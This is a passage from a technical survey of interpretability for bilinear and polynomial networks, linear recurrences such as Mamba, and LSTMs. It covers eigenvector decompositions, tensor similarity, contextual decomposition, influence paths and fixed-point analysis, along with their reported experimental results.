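Lx ⊙ Rx = Lp ⊙ Rp + Lp ⊙ Rq + Lq ⊙ Rp + Lq ⊙ Rq

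Sharkey used a bilinear layer to extend Elhage and colleagues' expansion of a one-layer transformer to the layer after attention. The bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of the same input, which is the sum of the current token's embedding and the output of each attention head. With 12 heads, each function has 13 terms, so the product expands into 169 pairs.

The pairs that combine a head with the present token's embedding are the easiest to interpret. For one order of the factors, such a term is

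Σ_s α_{t,s} D(L W_OV W_E e_s ⊙ R W_E e_t)

where e_s and e_t pick out the source and present tokens. Multiplied by W_U, it gives an effect on every logit that depends on both tokens. A bilinear layer after the head can therefore predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising "keep … in bay", for example with one hidden unit that multiplies "keep" by "in" and writes "mind", and another for "at" and "bay". Mamba's output gate can do the same, but its SiLU keeps the correction out of the expansion.

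A pair of heads brings in two source tokens, each with its own mixing weight. These weights still have to be recorded, because the attention layer still has a softmax. Sharkey's expansion removes the obstacle that stopped Elhage and colleagues at the MLPs, but applying it to a new text requires recording the attention patterns again.

### Reading one layer from its eigenvectors

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a tensor with 134 million entries, so one needs a way to find the important ones. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from an output direction u that already has a meaning, such as the logit of one class. The layer's output in that direction is

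xᵀQx, with Q_{jk} = Σ_i u_i T_{ijk}

Many matrices Q give the same function. Since x_j x_k = x_k x_j, only the sum Q_{jk} + Q_{kj} matters, and one can replace Q by its symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_n and orthogonal eigenvectors v_n, so

xᵀQx = Σ_n λ_n (v_nᵀx)²

The pairwise products are now a sum of squares, with no interactions between eigenvectors. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the output depends mostly on their eigenvectors.

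For example, a layer that computes x₁x₂ has a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues ½ and −½ and eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its output is therefore ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If only x₁ is active, the two terms cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore indicates an AND-like computation.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For MNIST handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, or sometimes like the whole digit. For the digit 5, two of them matched the horizontal top stroke at different heights. Across training runs, the leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

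The pictures of the eigenvectors were clean only when noise was added to the training images. Without it, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting that is visible without running the model. Pearce and colleagues also used such eigenvectors to build masks that, when added to an image, pushed the classifier towards a chosen digit. The masks lowered accuracy more than randomly shuffled versions did.

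They then tried a public interpretability challenge, in which a network labels an image by whether it resembles either a hidden target image or that image's negative. In a bilinear network trained on the task, a single eigenvector matched the target. This case is favourable because a squared dot product responds equally to a pattern and its opposite. They had to train a new network because the method doesn't apply to the challenge's original one.

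In language models, the useful output directions are less obvious. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a learned dictionary. In a six-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories, they studied a feature that responds to words such as "not" and makes words such as "good" more likely. Its two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, a pattern that indicates an AND. Features for negation and negative sentiment had little effect separately but a strong effect together, so the layer predicts a positive word where a negative one would otherwise have followed. A value computed from only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

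Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also measured many features in three models of up to 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors brought the correlation above 0.75. The layer's interactions come from its weights, but they are interpreted using features that an autoencoder learns from data, and the correlations depended heavily on that autoencoder. In a separate test, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

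### Deeper networks

One can repeat the procedure through several layers by treating each eigenvector of a later layer as an output direction of the layer before it. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, did this for a digit classifier with two bilinear layers. In a one-layer version, keeping 10 eigenvectors per digit had reduced accuracy by less than 1%. With two layers, the second layer typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue, each with its own set of first-layer eigenvectors. For the digit 6, the eigenvectors in the positive set showed sharp strokes of a 6, and those in the negative set showed vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suggest that the negative set rejects images that only loosely resemble a 6.

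The number of eigenvectors multiplies with each layer. At a width of 300, two layers give up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and three layers give 27 million. The paper concludes that this decomposition is unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic models.

Yet the whole network is still a polynomial, because composing polynomials gives another polynomial. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer polynomials for the nonlinear part of an interpretable model. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to analyse all layers together. Its χ-nets are stacks of L bilinear layers with constants appended, and their outputs contain terms of every degree up to 2^L.

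The algorithm of Dooms and colleagues works in three steps:

1. Starting from the input, change the basis of each layer so that its output directions are orthonormal, and pass the remaining factor on to the next layer. The network's function stays the same.
2. For each connection between layers, compute how much each hidden direction matters to the function of the entire network.
3. Delete the least important directions.

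The algorithm never writes out the terms, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. A three-layer network that recognised digits in photographs of house numbers lost no accuracy when the algorithm removed about 70% of its hidden dimensions. By one measure of how many directions matter at each connection, analysing each layer separately gave between 83 and 229, while analysing the layers jointly gave between 2 and 13. Part of the reason is that interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the first two layers' weights by size, so those layers mostly added up features without multiplying them.

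χ-nets were slightly less accurate than ordinary networks with ReLU, a common activation function. With one layer they scored 83.8% against 85.7%, and with four layers 86.5% against 88.0%.

### Attention without a softmax

A transformer with bilinear MLPs still has a softmax in every head. Bilinear attention replaces it by the product of two scores:

α_{t,s} = (x_tᵀ M₁ x_s)(x_tᵀ M₂ x_s)

where M₁ and M₂ are two separate QK matrices. The head then adds up α_{t,s} W_OV x_s as usual. Each term contains x_t twice and x_s three times, so its degree is 5. As in RetNet, no other token affects the mixing weight.

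In a transformer made only of such heads, bilinear MLPs and the residual stream, every path from tokens to logits is a fixed multilinear function. All three kinds of composition appear in the same sum, as they do in RetNet's recurrence. Normalisation layers are an exception unless they can be merged into the weights. Dooms and colleagues divide by a single average computed during training, which stays constant afterwards.

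The degree is still enormous in a deep model. Each pair of attention and MLP layers multiplies it by 10, so 12 pairs reach a degree of 10¹². That produces too many terms to list, so any practical analysis has to work on the factored weights.

### Comparing two networks by their weights

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) develops one such analysis, tensor similarity. It measures how close two polynomial networks are as functions, without running either on data.

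Different weights can compute the same function, so comparing weight matrices directly doesn't work. For example, a layer that multiplies x₁ by x₂ and one that multiplies x₂ by x₁ have tensors with a cosine similarity of 0, which rises to 1 once both tensors are made symmetric. Making the tensors symmetric works for polynomials of any degree, because each polynomial has exactly one symmetric tensor.

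Tensor similarity compares two networks by taking the cosine between their symmetric tensors, weighted so that it equals the agreement between the networks' outputs averaged over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. A value of 1 means one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's. The full tensors would be too large to store, so the computation passes a small matrix of inner products from layer to layer.

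In one experiment, the researchers put a backdoor into a network that classified house numbers. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" to 96% of stamped images while keeping 81% test accuracy on clean ones. They then compared checkpoints saved before and after this training and measured how sharply each method separated the two groups:

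| Comparison method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

The last method works best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without the trigger and linked it to the right digit. But it did this by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints, which someone with only the finished model would not have.

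In a second experiment, a single bilinear layer learned modular addition. Networks trained on this task often memorise their training examples first and answer new ones correctly only much later. Earlier work showed that the final solution represents numbers by waves of a few frequencies. Tensor similarity between checkpoints showed that the layer's function kept changing after accuracy on new examples had become perfect, and the frequencies also settled only near the end of training.

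Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct phases, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Averaging over random inputs is a weakness for language, because a mechanism can matter on random vectors but never on text. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at finding which components caused them. As a next step, they suggest comparing individual paths in the manner of Elhage and colleagues.

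### The cost for transformers

Using bilinear MLPs sacrifices little performance. In an early comparison by Noam Shazeer, which Sharkey cites, models had about 120 million parameters, and bilinear MLPs did at least as well per parameter as MLPs with common activation functions and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found that a SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss as a bilinear one, but that the difference disappeared when both models trained for the same time.

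One can also convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama-1.1B, which has SwiGLU layers, and gradually made its SiLU functions linear while training it on another 400 million tokens. This raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with the same training without the conversion.

There is less evidence for bilinear attention. Logan Riggs Smith, a senior author on the tensor similarity paper, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of bilinear or non-bilinear MLP and attention. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches to reach the same loss.

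That comparison treated all training steps as equally fast, although softmax attention ran faster because its code was optimised. Bilinear attention also had about 10% more parameters. On models about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects they were disadvantaged by training settings that others had tuned for softmax attention at that size, but didn't run the wider search needed to test this. These models also normalised their queries and keys, so they were not strictly polynomial. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

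Readable weights have not yet made such models easy to understand. Riggs reports that reverse-engineering a language task in one is still very hard. Few researchers have tried. In their survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) count only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse models through their multilinear structure.

### Bilinear attention as a recurrence

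The transformer results carry over to some recurrent models immediately, because bilinear attention is itself a recurrence. The product of two dot products is one dot product between longer vectors:

(q¹ᵀk¹)(q²ᵀk²) = (q¹ ⊗ q²)ᵀ(k¹ ⊗ k²)

Here ⊗ lists every product of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. With q¹ = (1, 2), k¹ = (3, 1), q² = (2, 0) and k² = (1, 4), the left side is (q¹ · k¹)(q² · k²) = 5 · 2 = 10. The right side is the dot product of q¹ ⊗ q² = (2, 0, 4, 0) and k¹ ⊗ k² = (3, 12, 1, 4), which is also 10.

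A head can therefore multiply from right to left, adding up keys and values before any query arrives:

H_t = H_{t−1} + (k¹_t ⊗ k²_t) v_tᵀ

y_t = H_tᵀ (q¹_t ⊗ q²_t)

This is linear attention with longer keys. It reads one token at a time and has a large state of fixed size. A head with 128 dimensions needs 128³ (about 2.1 million) numbers, compared with 16,384 for an ordinary linear attention head. The recurrent form takes less computation than comparing all pairs of tokens only for texts longer than roughly 128² (16,384) tokens.

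So a model can keep a running state and still have a fixed degree. Multiplying H_{t−1} by a constant decay would leave the degree at 5, just as RetNet's decays leave it at 3. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) describes another recurrent design of fixed degree, in which the memory is a time-invariant linear system and a polynomial of limited degree computes the output from the state.

If the decay is computed from the input, the degree is no longer fixed, because even a linear decay adds a factor for every token after s.

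The number of distinct tokens in a single term makes this harder to interpret more than the degree does. Degree alone can't explain the difficulty, since a deep bilinear transformer has a far higher degree. In one layer of bilinear attention, a term of degree 5 contains only two distinct positions, s and t, so one matrix or tensor describes every such pair. With an input-dependent decay, a term can contain every token from s to t, so its effect depends on that whole stretch of text.

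### Products of state and input

Some recurrent models accept this growth and keep everything else as simple as possible. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed one specifically to be interpretable. It has a separate matrix W and vector b for each token in its vocabulary:

h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t−1} + b_{x_t}

The subscript x_t here stands for the token itself. There is no other nonlinearity before the final softmax over next tokens. In the terms of the previous section, the network is a weighted automaton. Token s contributes exactly

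W_out W_{x_t} ⋯ W_{x_{s+1}} b_{x_s}

to the logits at token t, where W_out maps the state to logits. Adding these contributions, plus a constant and a term from the initial state, gives the logits.

Foerster and colleagues trained the network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. After "annual reve", it predicted "n", as in "revenue". The contributions of the characters in "reve" alone favoured "r", as in "reverse", and those from "annual" changed the answer to "n". The average size of a contribution fell quickly over about ten characters and more slowly after that. Predictions using only the ten most recent characters were almost as good as those using all of them.

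The contribution of "annual" still passes through the matrices for all the later characters, so it isn't a property of "annual" alone.

At 1.28 million parameters, the network matched an LSTM, with 1.58 bits per character against 1.59 (lower is better). A version that used the same transition matrix for every token reached only 3.1, or 2.15 with a nonlinear function after the recurrence. Input-dependent transitions can therefore improve performance substantially, at least in a single layer without MLPs above it.

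The network did less well on larger tests. On a benchmark of news text, it reached 1.36 bits per character, compared with 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. It also fell behind when each token was a pair of characters, which Foerster and colleagues attribute partly to splitting the same number of parameters among many more matrices. If the network kept its 216 state entries but used a modern vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its matrices would contain about 2.3 billion numbers.

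Ebrahimi and Memisevic study a version that shares parameters between tokens, in which x_t is an embedding vector:

h_t[i] = Σ_{j,k} W_{ijk} h_{t−1}[j] x_t[k]

A bilinear recurrent update uses the same kind of third-order tensor as a bilinear layer, with the old state in place of one copy of the input. It can also be factored in the same way, as h_t = D(Lx_t ⊙ Rh_{t−1}). The full version can provably simulate any finite-state machine, and the restricted versions can be ordered by which state-tracking tasks each can learn.

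They trained each model on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested it on sequences of 500. The table shows scores for tasks with ten possible values. A score of 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first task adds digits modulo 10, the second follows a randomly generated machine, and the third also includes subtraction and multiplication.

| Model | Addition | Random machine | Mixed arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
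| Full tensor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transition in blocks of 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocks of 8 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Blocks of 2 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Diagonal | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mamba, one layer | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Ebrahimi and Memisevic put Mamba at the bottom of the hierarchy, below even the diagonal bilinear model. The diagonal model can track parity because an input of one can multiply a state entry by a negative number and an input of zero by a positive number, so the entry's sign records the parity. Mamba's decays are exponentials, which are always positive, so they can't flip the sign. On long parity sequences, the diagonal model scored 1.00 and Mamba scored about 0.

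Mamba's scores on the other two tasks seem to contradict this ranking. Part of the discrepancy may come from the random machines, in which one input can send two different states to the same next state. Older information then becomes irrelevant, so a model that remembers only the last few symbols can do fairly well.

Unlike the switched network, these models have no write term. Adding such a term made no difference to the full tensor, but it cut a rotation-based model's scores on addition from near perfect to about zero. Without a write term, the state is the product of all the transitions so far, applied to the initial state, so it has no separate contributions from earlier tokens and no mixing weights α_{t,s}. The switched network's write term lets Foerster and colleagues read off what "annual" contributed.

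The full tensor also needs many parameters, about 16.8 million for the 256 inputs and 256 state entries in these experiments. If the input and state widths grow together, the number of parameters grows with the cube of the width.

Despite its growing degree, a single layer of this kind would allow a comparison like tensor similarity. Let W_k be the transition matrix for the k-th input coordinate in one model and W′_k the matching one in another. If the inputs at different tokens are independent and standard normal, the average product of the two states, G_t, follows

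G_t = Σ_k W_k G_{t−1} W′_kᵀ

Each token requires one update of a fixed-size matrix, so the exponentially many terms never appear. This shortcut fails for deeper layers, whose inputs at neighbouring tokens are not independent.

### What a bilinear Mamba would give up

Making a Mamba layer polynomial would require replacing its SiLU functions, softplus and exponential. The SiLU functions are probably the easiest to remove. Mamba-3 already drops the one before the recurrence, and Pitorro and Treviso retrained Mamba without it with little loss in performance. The output gate could become a linear function, which would make it the second factor of a bilinear layer. The gradual conversion that worked on TinyLlama might work here too, though Pearce and colleagues tried it only on MLPs.

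The decay involves a harder choice. One option is to make it constant while keeping the write strength, the write and read vectors and the output gate linear in the input. In a Mamba-2 layer, each term would then be

γ^{t−s} (C_tᵀB_s) Δ_s u_s ⊙ z_t

with two factors from token t and three from token s. This is a polynomial of degree 5 at every distance, with the same division of factors as in bilinear attention. The layer could still match tokens by content, choose what to write and gate its output, but it could no longer erase its state in response to what it reads. Gu and Dao's comparison of constant and input-dependent parameters did not include this combination.

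The other option is to make the decay a linear function of the input. The layer then stays selective but loses both the fixed degree and the guarantee that decays lie between 0 and 1. A factor of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies the old state by about 21,000. Ebrahimi and Memisevic avoid overflow by rescaling the state as they go, which is harmless only because their recurrence has no write term. If it had one, rescaling the old state would change its size relative to the contributions of new tokens.

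None of the studies discussed here trained a Mamba model that is polynomial throughout. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues came close with their polynomial decays, but they kept the SiLU functions around the recurrence.

*Bilinear Input Modulation for Mamba* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) instead adds products of state and input to Mamba. The model keeps the exponential decay, the softplus, the convolution and the output gate, so it is no easier to expand than Mamba. However, one variant adds an input-dependent full matrix to the diagonal decay. It reduced the average error to less than a third of Mamba's on a standard prediction task in which the next value depends on products of earlier ones.

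The added matrix has no limit on its size. On a second task, predicting the motion of a pendulum pushed by delayed inputs, training diverged in one of 11 runs. A second variant had the lowest average error on both tasks. It passes the previous state through a tanh and uses the result to modify the input before the layer computes its step size and its write and read vectors. Its gates therefore depend on the state, so the recurrence is no longer linear in the state.

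## What changes when a recurrence is nonlinear in its own state?

Mamba computes each layer's gates from that layer's input, so one can compute every gate in a layer before running its recurrence. In an LSTM, an sLSTM or a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, each gate also depends on the layer's output at the previous token. A gate in these networks can therefore change later gates in its own layer.

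In Mamba, a chain of gates in which each influences the next can include at most one gate per layer, so a 24-layer model allows at most 24 gates in a chain. In an LSTM of the same depth, the chain can also move from one token to the next within a layer, so it can include 1,023 gates on a 1,000-token text. A fixed-gate expansion records all these gates but not their influence on one another.

### Two steps of an LSTM

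An LSTM layer keeps a vector of cells c_t and computes

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f y_{t−1} + b_f)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ v_t

y_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The input gate i_t and the output gate o_t have the same form as the forget gate f_t, with their own matrices. The value v_t does too, except that it uses tanh in place of the sigmoid. Starting from empty cells, two steps give

c_1 = i_1 ⊙ v_1

c_2 = f_2 ⊙ i_1 ⊙ v_1 + i_2 ⊙ v_2

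This has one term per token, like the unrolled recurrence of Mamba, but f_2, i_2 and v_2 all depend on y_1, which equals o_1 ⊙ tanh(i_1 ⊙ v_1). Token 1 therefore affects c_2 in four ways. Part of what it wrote stays in the cells, and it also changes how much the layer keeps (f_2), how much the layer writes (i_2) and what the layer writes (v_2). Fixing the gates removes the effects on f_2 and i_2.

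Suppose one cell marks negation, with an output of 0.75 after "not" and 0 after "so". A second cell collects sentiment. Its input gate is σ(3 − 8m), where m is the marker cell's previous output. Before gating, "good" always has the value 0.8. After "so", the gate is 0.953 and "good" adds 0.762 to the sentiment cell. After "not", the gate is 0.047 and "good" adds only 0.038.

On "not good", the fixed-gate expansion of the sentiment cell gives the right total but attributes 0.038 to "good" and nothing to "not", the word that determined the total. If we keep the gates recorded on "so good" but replace "so" with "not", the expansion still predicts 0.762. A single Mamba layer can't compute this function in its recurrence unless its short convolution combines "good" with the word before it, because its write strength for "good" would otherwise be the same after "so" and "not". It would need a second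 layer, and a path expansion can then trace the first layer's effect up to the second layer's softplus.

In sLSTM, one part of the feedback is easier to separate. Its input gate is an exponential, so it splits exactly into two factors:

i_t = exp(W_i x_t + b_i) ⊙ exp(R_i y_{t−1})

The left factor depends only on the current input and the right factor only on the previous output, so the logarithm of the write strength is the token's own score plus a correction for context. However, y_{t−1} depends on the previous token's gates, which depend on y_{t−2}, and so on back to the start of the text.

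### Scoring words with the gates fixed

Researchers extracted a good deal from trained LSTMs anyway, mostly before 2021. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started from the same unrolled sum that later work derived for Mamba:

c_t = Σ_{s≤t} (f_t ⊙ ⋯ ⊙ f_{s+1}) ⊙ i_s ⊙ v_s

They treated each term as one word's contribution. To score a word, they added the terms in order and measured how much that word's term changed the output. They then collected phrases of up to five words with consistently high scores and ranked them. They used the ranked list as a classifier, in which the highest-ranked phrase found in a text determines the answer.

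On WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions about films with matching Wikipedia articles, the LSTM answered 80.1% correctly and the phrase list 74.3%. Typical phrases were "written by" and "that stars", each followed by a name. A list based on scores that ignored later forget gates reached 69.4%, and one based on gradients 57.4%. The recorded gates therefore help identify which words matter.

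The additive scores are less reliable when words modify one another, because i_s and v_s depend on everything before word s. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) tested the scores on film reviews containing a long phrase with the opposite sentiment to the whole review. The scores were higher for the negative phrases than for the positive ones.

### Dividing the gates among the words

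Murdoch, Liu and Yu's method, contextual decomposition, splits a layer's output at every token into a part due to a chosen phrase alone and a part that involves other words. To do this, it divides the input and forget gates among their inputs instead of recording each gate as one number. It records the output gate as one number because dividing that gate too did not improve the results.

To do this, it has to turn a sigmoid or tanh of a sum into a sum. If φ is the function and a and b are the two parts of its argument, a receives

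½ [φ(a) − φ(0) + φ(a + b) − φ(b)]

This is the average effect of adding a before b and after b. With more parts, the method averages over all orders, except that it always adds a bias first. The input gate, the forget gate and the value then become sums, so the products in the cell update multiply out. The method assigns products that involve only the phrase and biases to the phrase's part, and products that involve any other word to the rest.

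In the "not good" example, if the 3 in the gate is a bias, the gate value of 0.047 splits into 0.953 from the bias and −0.905 from "not". Multiplying both by the value 0.8 gives a contribution of 0.762 from "good" alone and −0.724 from the combination of "not" and "good". These add up to the correct 0.038, and the effect of "not" is now visible.

Murdoch and colleagues found the same behaviour in trained networks. In "used to be my favorite", their method, contextual decomposition, rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas four earlier methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. On the reviews with a long dissenting phrase, they measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, a gradient method 0.61 and the additive scores 0. It had no such lead for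 single words on Yelp reviews, where its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the coefficients of a simple word-based classifier, compared with 0.56 for the additive scores.

The parts always sum to the true output, but how the method divides the output among them depends on the averaging rule. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method is therefore only an approximation and can't give the exact effect of a particular word. The method's results also apply to one text at a time, like those of a fixed-gate expansion.

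### Paths through the gates

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) came closest to a path expansion in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They studied how a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia chooses between "run" and "runs" after a subject such as "boys". They started with a number-neutral subject, halfway between the singular and plural embeddings, and moved it gradually towards the real word, taking the derivative of the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms along the way. By the chain rule, this derivative is a sum over paths through the network, including paths through gates.

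Within one layer at one token, influence can travel through the value, the input gate, the forget gate or the output gate, so two layers give 4 · 4 = 16 paths when the verb directly follows the subject. The number rises steeply as more words separate them, because each layer's output feeds all four signals at the next token. The table compares Lu and colleagues' counts with those for a similar network whose gates and values depend only on the layer's current input. It also shows the largest path's share of the total positive influence.

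| Words between subject and verb | Paths in the LSTM | Paths without feedback | Largest path, singular subject | Largest path, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| 3 | 6,946 | 42 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 41,561 | 51 | 7% | 3% |

The largest path was the same in every type of sentence. At the subject, it ran through the first layer's value and cells, then through the second layer's value. It stayed in the second layer's cells until the verb. Two of that layer's 650 cells carried most of the path's influence, and an earlier study had found the same two by switching off cells one at a time.

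This path passes through no gate, so a fixed-gate expansion would have included it. To test how much it explains, Lu and colleagues computed only the subject's values and held every other gate and value at its average over many sentences. On sentences with three and four intervening words, the full model chose the right verb 87% and 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% and 69% with only the subject's path, and to 51% and 55%, close to guessing, with everything except that path.

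Lu and colleagues conclude that the path accounts for most of the model's handling of agreement. The path is clearly necessary, but alone it recovers only about half of the model's margin over guessing. They expect its share to keep shrinking as sentences get longer.

The method also explained some of the model's errors. In "the boys behind the tree", the singular "tree" wrongly pushes the model toward a singular verb through the same kind of path. Removing that path for the intervening noun raised accuracy to 93% and 99%, higher than the full model's.

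### How much the feedback contributes

An LSTM with feedback might not rely on it much. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* by removing parts of the LSTM and retraining it. The table shows the perplexity of two sizes of language model on the Penn Treebank.

| Variant | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 |
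| No feedback to the values | 80.5 | 76.0 |
| No feedback to the values or the gates | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 |

In the first two variants, the values are also linear in the layer's input, with no tanh. The variant with no feedback is linear in its state, like Mamba. It matched the full LSTM at medium size and was about 5% worse at large size. On a translation task, it scored 37.0 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 38.2 for the full LSTM and 26.5 for a version without gates. Levy and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned for the full LSTM, so the comparison probably understates how well the simpler variants can perform.

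Levy and colleagues conclude that an LSTM's power comes mainly from the weighted sum that its gates compute. Their results also suggest that feedback to the gates matters more than feedback to the values. Removing feedback to the values slightly improved the language models, but then removing it from the gates as well raised the large model's perplexity from 76.0 to 82.9. Because they retrained each variant, these results show what a network can do without feedback, which may differ from how an ordinary trained LSTM works.

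### Linearising around fixed points

Another approach treats the trained network as a dynamical system and looks for states where it stays put. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find such fixed points numerically, by searching for states at which the network's speed is zero or very small. Near a fixed point h*, the update is approximately linear:

h_t ≈ h* + J_h (h_{t−1} − h*) + J_x x_t

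The matrices J_h and J_x are the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state and the input. They include the effects that pass through the gates, which a fixed-gate expansion leaves out. If the state stays near h*, an input d tokens back contributes J_h^d J_x x_{t−d}. The factor J_h^d J_x is the kernel of a time-invariant layer, so near h* the network has modes whose decay rates can be read from J_h.

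Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember whether the most recent pulse on each of three inputs was +1 or −1. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three memories. Saddle points lay between them, attracting the network's state from most directions and repelling it along one. When they gradually strengthened an input pulse, the state came closer to a saddle point and then crossed to a new memory.

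A nonlinear network can store several separate memories and pull a slightly disturbed state back to the nearest one. A layer that is linear in its state can't do this, because under a constant input its fixed points, if it has any, form a single point or a continuous line, plane or larger flat space. A disturbance to its state fades at the same rate as a memory stored in the same direction.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network that classify reviews. In nearly all of them, the fixed points lay approximately along a line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted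 about 1,000 tokens, much longer than the average review of about 175 words. The network was mostly keeping a running count of positive and negative words.

The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over many steps, and a linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the task itself doesn't explain the drop. The task was also easy for this kind of analysis, since a classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5% on IMDB film reviews, more than the LSTM's 86.9%.

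A running count of positive and negative words can't explain how a network handles "not bad", because it ignores word order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) found that shuffling the words of Yelp reviews lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4%, so the network used word order. Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the state off the line, and it returned over the next five to ten tokens. While the state was off the line, J_x had different values, so the next words had different effects than they would have had on it.

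A single linearisation can't show this, because it holds J_x constant. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore compared J_x before and after each of the 10,000 most common words and selected the words that changed it most. After these words, the displacements from the line lay almost entirely in a plane, with negations on one side and intensifiers on the other. Adding such effects to a word-counting model recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage over plain word counting.

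It is unclear how far this approach extends to language models. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how a network that sorts texts into N classes generally keeps its running evidence in N − 1 dimensions. A language model does not have a short list of classes. Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with higher-dimensional ones.

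### What a linear recurrence can't track

Keeping a recurrence linear in its state makes it easier to expand, but it can also limit what the recurrence computes. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved such a limit for S4 and Mamba, using the complexity class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, if the circuits grow only polynomially with the input and may contain threshold gates. (A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1.)

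The proof unrolls the recurrence to write a Mamba layer's output as a sum over tokens. Each term contains a product of diagonal matrices, which reduces to ordinary products of numbers. Constant-depth circuits can compute long sums and products of numbers, at least at the precision the proof assumes. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute a fixed number of Mamba layers, however long the text is.

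Some simple state-tracking problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is to follow five objects through a series of swaps and say where each ends up. This problem is complete for NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, so TC⁰ circuits cannot solve it unless the two classes are equal. Merrill and colleagues describe the conjecture that the classes differ as widely held. The same limit applies to tracking a chess position from moves written as pairs of squares. Transformers have this limit too.

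A one-layer recurrent network with a nonlinear state update can solve the swap problem for texts of any length. In experiments, Merrill and colleagues gave models sequences of permutations and asked for the combined result after each one. A one-layer recurrent network learned the task at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, although S4 and Mamba never needed more than the transformer. They also needed more layers for longer sequences on an easier task that does have solutions in TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether these models can't express such a solution with a fixed number of layers or can but have trouble learning it.

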